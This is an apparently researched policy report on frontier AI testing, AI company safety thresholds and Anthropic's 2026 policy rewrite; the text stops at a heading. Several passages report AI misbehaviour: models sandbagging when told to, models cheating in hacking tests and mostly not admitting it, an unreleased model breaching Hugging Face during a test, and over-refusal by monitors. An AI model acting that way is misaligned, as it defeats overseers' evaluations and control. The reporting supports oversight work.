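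More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations set out a stricter standard in an open letter in September 2026, after several company chiefs had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that control what they publish, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Government institutes easily meet the conditions on ownership and pay. The 2024 tests did less well on the letter's requirement that evaluators disclose the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation. The letter also asks evaluators to examine the company's training, oversight and safeguard practices, whereas AISI and CAISI had examined only the model.

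### From single tests to trends

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined the results of its studies of more than 30 frontier systems. By then, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, their success rate had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

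The biology work had moved well beyond multiple-choice questions. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The study measured uplift, which is much closer to what the weapons thresholds concern than any test the institutes published in 2024. However, it tested only whether people could write the instructions, and a novice with good instructions may still fail to carry them out in the laboratory.

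AISI found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported that success rates on simplified tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to self-replicate. Some models could deliberately underperform when testers told them to, which would undermine any threshold based on test scores.

The UK government presented the publication as a way to strengthen transparency and public understanding. It helps people see how fast the technology is moving, but it is much less useful for checking a company's promises, because AISI combined its results and did not set out to compare particular models or developers. Readers can see that safeguards vary greatly but can't tell whose are weak. Although the 2024 reports covered far less, they named the model and described its flaws.

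AISI still publishes some tests of named models. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It has published newer trend results in separate studies. According to AISI, by May 2026 the length of hacking tasks that models could manage was doubling every few months, and the pace was increasing. AISI also found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

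Other findings cast doubt on the tests themselves. In July 2026, AISI published a study of whether frontier models break the rules in its hacking tests. Each of the five models in the study did so, and most did not own up when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that reaches the right answer by a forbidden shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to track how easily overseers can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

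### The international network

Governments had meanwhile begun to coordinate their testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they founded in November 2024, the month of the Claude report. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI and CAISI had also dropped "safety" from their names. In 2026 the network's ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose companies make the leading open-weight models, is not a member.

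The network has no power over developers. Its members share methods and sometimes test together. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members also have national interests to protect. After a meeting in San Diego, CAISI (2026) promised to continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for rigorous measurement.

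The members at that meeting agreed on some basics, which AISI listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report each test separately, give the uncertainty in their results and explain their main findings in terms policymakers can follow. The members had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose, or on whether each test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Without such a theory, it is hard to connect a test score to a threshold.

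The network completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. This practical manual advises outside evaluators to divide the questions into separate groups: a handful for early experiments, about 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators who adjust their methods on the same questions they use for the score can make a model look more capable than it is. The manual also advises them to keep full records, including the settings they tried and discarded, and to state whether safeguards were on or off. It recommends reading samples of the model's work for signs that it cheated or noticed it was being tested. A model may notice without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet know how to measure that.

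These rules are sound, and following them would have answered some questions about the 2024 tests. But they apply only to the cheapest kind of evaluation, in which a computer does the scoring. The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, uplift studies or assessments by subject experts, and it deals with agents only briefly. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow every rule and still have no agreed way to tell whether a score puts a model over a company's threshold. The network planned to work next on further common problems, particularly the testing of agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

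## The first safeguards triggered by thresholds, in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could not show that the model was below a capability threshold for weapons. Eight weeks later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. These were the first models for which either company switched on the safeguards that its framework reserved for a higher level of danger, though neither had established that its model had reached that level.

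### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally sorted models into classes, but from October 2024 they mainly described sets of safeguards. ASL-2, the baseline for every model, and ASL-3, the next level up, each had a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of a model's weights. ASL-2 security only had to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security also had to stop organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic had not yet written the standards for ASL-4.

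Capability thresholds determined when a model needed stronger safeguards. The threshold considered in May 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's policy defined it in two ways. Under the main text, the model has to help people make or obtain such a weapon *and* deploy it. The appendix sets a lower bar, under which significant help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one is enough. Anthropic's report on the new safeguards repeated both wordings.

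To apply the threshold, testers had to compare what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers were assumed to have money and up to a year, but to start with no expertise. Anthropic conceded that this comparison is hard to make. It also kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government institutes. Everyone else had to judge the company's decisions by the vaguer public wording.

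A new model needed full testing if it was notably more capable than the last one tested, or if six months of improvements had built up. Testers had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. They had to identify the likeliest routes to a catastrophe, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out. If they could not make that case, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply ASL-3 and check whether the model also needed ASL-4. If ASL-3 wasn't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would have to withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them.

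This rule put the burden of proof on whoever claimed that a model was safe. But the 2024 rewrite that introduced it also removed the policy's fixed tests, its 1% allowance for extra elicitation and its sixfold safety margin. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. That is probably true, but outsiders can check the result of a fixed test, and they can't judge an overall case without seeing the evidence.

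### Testing Claude Opus 4

Most of Anthropic's tests were what it calls rule-out evaluations, in which a poor score shows that a model is below the threshold but a good score is inconclusive. Testers need rule-in evaluations, which are usually uplift trials, to show that a model is over the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), staff tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They concentrated on biology and ran no chemical weapons tests of their own, drawing instead on risk analysis by AISI and CAISI. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but shared only high-level results with the company to protect secret information.

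The biology results were mixed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail. For two long virology tasks that the model performed as an agent, Anthropic had decided that a score under 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3, a score over 80% would rule it in, and anything between would call for more testing. The model scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. A separate multiple-choice virology test could no longer rule a model out, because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten its pass mark, the experts' average of 22.1%.

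The uplift trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. A second group also had Claude Opus 4, and a third had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, both with safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score, and the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42%, or 1.70 times.

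Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's result was below 2.8 times. All the participants had made critical mistakes, and a written plan is only a weak proxy for a weapon. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close" to the lower threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

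That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. The averages had margins of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the true averages lay at the edges of those margins, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 could have been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times, well past the upper line. But the same arithmetic gives a maximum of 4.4 times for Claude Sonnet 4, which also scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, too high to rule it out. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, relying on the results as a whole, including Deloitte's finding that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. The company may well have been right, but "cannot rule out" was evidently an overall judgement that no single test result triggered automatically.

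Anthropic's Frontier Red Team summarised the evidence in a report, and a second internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed. The policy gave them the final say, but they consulted outside experts and sent the results to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

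After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model even if it had not yet found them necessary, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and expected to learn from using them. So when the tests of Claude Opus 4 proved inconclusive, Anthropic did not have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model without adequate safeguards.

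### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users send to Claude and what it produces, and block a narrow range of dangerous material in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses of the model and generated artificial examples of each.

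The classifiers are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past all of a system's defences. Experts had told Anthropic that a weapon-maker would need a model's help many times over a long period. The company therefore focused more on preventing steady access to dangerous help than on blocking isolated facts, many of which are easy to find elsewhere. It also set up slower systems to review conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new jailbreak. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

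Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights from theft. An employee who wants access to the weights has to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, giving the company more chance to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and planned to tighten it. The company had predicted in its policy that ASL-3 would need 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, and it put the actual share at 5.2%.

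The two executives who decided that the model needed these safeguards also decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the security controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic had also promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but it would check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

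### The security standard changes eight days earlier

Anthropic had narrowed the security standard on 14 May. On 22 May, it announced that the standard was in effect (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The older version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the thieves the company had to stop. The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. It counted insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

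Critics accused Anthropic of quietly backing away from its safety commitments. On 31 March, it had already dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The company said that this promise would have added needless complexity. The timing of the May change made it look as if Anthropic had weakened a standard it couldn't meet, and outsiders couldn't check whether it would have met the old one.

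Anthropic gave its reason in the policy's change log. The biological threat it was worried about involves many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to make that possible. The company judged that employees did not significantly affect the risk, because few of them would be capable of stealing the weights.

This is persuasive for an employee who steals the weights and keeps them. It is much less persuasive for one who sells or publishes them, since a single leak could give any number of people a model without classifiers, and Anthropic could not take it back. In its report on the safeguards, the company warned that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that worried it most. Anthropic did publish and explain the change, as the Seoul commitments require. The two-person approval rule also makes theft by insiders harder,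 regardless of what the standard requires, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat. In biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. It also needs security controls to protect the model's weights. For a Critical model,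 it needs safeguards during development.

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give "meaningful" help to novices. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the threshold covers much the same people as Anthropic's. When OpenAI issued the second version, it said its tests had so far shown that its most advanced models were too weak to pose severe risks of this kind, even without safeguards.

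ChatGPT agent was not much more capable than those models. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, it did no better than its predecessors, all of which had beaten the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than they had but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found it roughly equal to OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help people who already had laboratory experience, although its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

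OpenAI treated the agent as High, although it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models had come close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements can take a model across it even if no single one looks important. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product to receive this classification for biological risk.

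The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, recommended the classification and found the safeguards sufficient. Under the framework, senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had written the threshold, decided how to treat its model and approved its own safeguards.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, each on making a different known biological agent. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for one of them. For one biological agent, people without ChatGPT agent averaged 44.7% (38 people) and those with it averaged 50.5% (48 people). For the other, the averages were 37.8% (48 people) and 36.9% (33 people). OpenAI designed the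 trial to detect a large effect. The results make one unlikely, but a smaller effect remains possible.

This trial cannot be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI's participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards in place. If the agent didn't help them, it may have lacked the knowledge or withheld it. The trial was evidence about whether the product was safe to release, and OpenAI listed it among its tests of safeguards. Anthropic had removed the safeguards to find out what the model itself could do, and testers need to do the same to judge a capability threshold.

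OpenAI trained the agent to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions in areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It also installed two monitors that cover all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags material about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the response is safe to show the user. OpenAI bans people who try to use the agent to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police.

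Sixteen people with relevant doctorates attacked early versions of these defences and submitted 179 results for review. Sixteen results exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk, and the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. CAISI and AISI also tested the safeguards on early versions of the system, which helped OpenAI find and repair weaknesses.

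OpenAI published much less than Anthropic about protection against theft. A short passage in its system card lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but gives no figures or results of outside tests. OpenAI reported only on the institutes' work on misuse. Readers had far more evidence about the agent's safeguards against misuse by customers than about its protection against theft.

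### Why "cannot rule out" became the trigger

By 2025 the leading models were passing many of the simpler tests, and the more demanding ones took time. Anthropic was still investigating whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 on the day it released the model. A company that waited for proof would have to either postpone the launch until the studies were finished or release the model with its old safeguards. Releasing it with the old safeguards could easily break the company's if-then commitment, because the model might already have the dangerous ability.

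Treating doubt as a trigger avoids this problem, and OpenAI continued this practice by taking the same precaution with the reasoning model in GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a model called Astra. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met that threshold.

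Acting too early has drawbacks, including for legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. That share may be quite different in ordinary use. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges, so the model may refuse to help a vaccine researcher with ordinary work. Exemptions for trusted users can reduce such refusals. Anthropic already had a system for granting them, while OpenAI was still building one when it launched the agent. The monitors also use computing power, though Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only a moderate amount.

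A company that acts early may also lose business to rivals that don't. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

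A less obvious drawback is that once a company has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to pay for the large trial that would establish whether the model needed them. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Until then, the public knew only that the company was unsure. A label such as "High" can apply both to a model that might give a novice some help and to one that certainly would.

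Acting too late is worse than acting too early, at least for biological weapons. A company can quickly loosen an overcautious filter, but it cannot take back stolen weights or what a model has taught an attacker. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on threats from weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. That praise seems deserved, since excess caution is easier to reverse.

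But caution disrupted the companies' plans fairly little in 2025. Both had prepared their safeguards in advance, and both could release their products on schedule with a filter aimed at one subject. At the next level up, Critical, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When doubt can stop a company's most important project, the executives who judge the evidence have a much stronger reason to find that it rules the danger out.

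### The levels then and now

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures to reduce it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that when a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The review has to show how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

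| Company | Levels in 2025 | What they required | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-2, ASL-3 and a planned ASL-4 | A set of safeguards against misuse and theft at each level | Scheme replaced in February |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Version 2 still in use in August, when OpenAI announced a rewrite |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Safety case review before release | Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in April |

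Anthropic's levels described safeguards, whereas the other two companies' levels describe what a model can do. This made it easier for Anthropic to act when it was unsure what a model could do, because it could put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without saying anything definite about the model's abilities. OpenAI had no level that described only safeguards, so it said that it would "treat" the agent as High.

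Google issued the third version of its framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large enough scale to cause severe harm. It also extended safety case reviews, which Google still conducts itself, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such models can be dangerous before any customer has access to them. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks, which should give the company earlier warning. Flynn and colleagues add that Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so it too does not wait for proof.

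After OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, one critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was a weak commitment because it did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and that OpenAI had not worked out what to do about Critical models. In May 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it met new legal requirements in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI was treating its newest general-purpose models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

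By then OpenAI had also run into the gap at the Critical level. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. It had just paused some work on Astra, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds when it declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

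## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was based on a promise to stop and wait if the company's safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain that promise.

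The promise had always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. So the old commitments were conditional too, at least in principle. Until 2026 Anthropic started from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did without them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place did not change.

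### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is built around a table with a row for each capability threshold. One column lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions. Another lists what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those measures itself.

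| Capability threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significant help for expert-backed teams with novel weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
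| Enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in risk reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Complete projects on security, monitoring and alignment, and publish risk reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

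The columns differ most in the last row. The industry recommendation there would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, which would protect a model's weights from state-level thieves. It would also require controls that even the company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic itself promises research projects and better record-keeping.

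The recommendations call for arguments much like safety cases, whereas the old policy listed required safeguards. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. It would prefer that third parties, ideally backed by national regulation, decide which arguments are good enough. No such body existed, so Anthropic would judge its own arguments in the meantime.

The new policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons among its thresholds, and it no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for either change. Less than two months later, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, a risk the policy had left out.

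The company also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February, two weeks before the threshold was dropped, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it but that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had by then begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its new frontier models, which address many of the same issues.

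### The roadmap and the risk reports

Under the old policy, Anthropic was under pressure to build safeguards because it would otherwise have to stop. Version 3.0 replaces that threat with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public, but the goals are not "hard commitments" and the company can revise them. It says only that it will "strive to avoid" making goals easier because it failed to reach them.

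Anthropic's record on its safety goals is fairly good so far. By April it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It had also set itself the harder goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" of managing this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after its own comparison of its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

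The second new requirement is a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks, including at least any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Covering internal models closes a gap, because companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, and the public might otherwise never learn about a dangerous model that a company kept for itself.

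In each report, Anthropic must present evidence of what its models can do, describe its safeguards and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also disclose where it departed from the safeguards it described last time and which roadmap goals it missed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too, and Anthropic must say what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. Anthropic may now continue despite an unacceptable risk, which its old promise was supposed to prevent, if it admits the risk and gives its reasons.

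### Who may review a report

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it has reached the threshold for automated research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions go that far.

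Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and a reason to be candid, so Anthropic should not pick a group whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. The reviewing organisation, the people working on the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close family, romantic partners and housemates of Anthropic's staff are also excluded.

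A reviewer sees nearly all of the report, because Anthropic may redact the reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic sends the copy within a week of the board receiving the report and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer has to say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, where it is wrong and whether the public redactions are justified. Reviewers must keep confidential details such as a model's size or cost secret, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

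These terms are good, and in some respects better than those AISI and CAISI had in 2024, when they could examine only the model. But the review normally begins after the two executives have approved the report, so a reviewer can embarrass the company but cannot delay anything. No government body is guaranteed a role in the approval or the review.

### Competitors

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on other companies. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match them, and will delay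 if necessary. If even one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

If three companies are about to build such a model and one of them is careless, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. This is probably the most likely situation, and it is the one that worries Anthropic most. The promises cover the situations in which a delay would disadvantage Anthropic least. That is consistent with the company's reasoning about competition, but it means little of the old promise remains in a close race.

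### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July. The threshold for automated research caused the most trouble. Under the February version, a model would reach it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

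Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for the models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to run at double the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of the automation of research. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much.

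Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, makes the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to research, and further acceleration must seem "likely". In April, it was enough that the trend "could" lead to further acceleration. Anthropic had decided that the threshold should not count as crossed if AI tools were merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because progress would then probably continue at the same pace.

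In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. A model now meets it only if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that this ignores other ways a model could help. The objection is fair, but the revision also made the threshold easier to meet in one respect. It now covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's, whereas the February text required weapons "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19.

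The revisions slightly strengthened outside checks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. But the revisions also narrowed staff access to the reports. Version 3.0 gave the full report to all staff with regular clearance. The July version guarantees it only to a group of at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

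### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite in a post on the day it took effect. It credited the old policy with pushing the company to build its classifiers against weapons misuse, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public event that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", where quick biology tests could not show whether its models were safe or dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

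Anthropic also cited the US government's shift toward putting competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for later thresholds. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easy requirements for its next safety level and then met them, but it said this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

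Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that a company rarely knows enough in advance to choose its binding commitments well. Incentives were also a problem because, as Williams and Freund explain, the prospect of very costly security work or a pause discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. A policy with milder consequences might produce more honest assessments.

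Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't necessarily make an if-then commitment unworkable, as long as the company can afford the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold. In 2026, however, the next safeguards were unaffordable or perhaps didn't exist, and ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else to share the cost.

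The remaining argument is that a lone pause may not reduce total risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He could be right if careless rivals are close behind, but he is less likely to be right if Anthropic is well ahead or if a pause would alarm governments enough to make them act. Because nobody had tried a lone pause, both sides were guessing about its effects.

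### The case against

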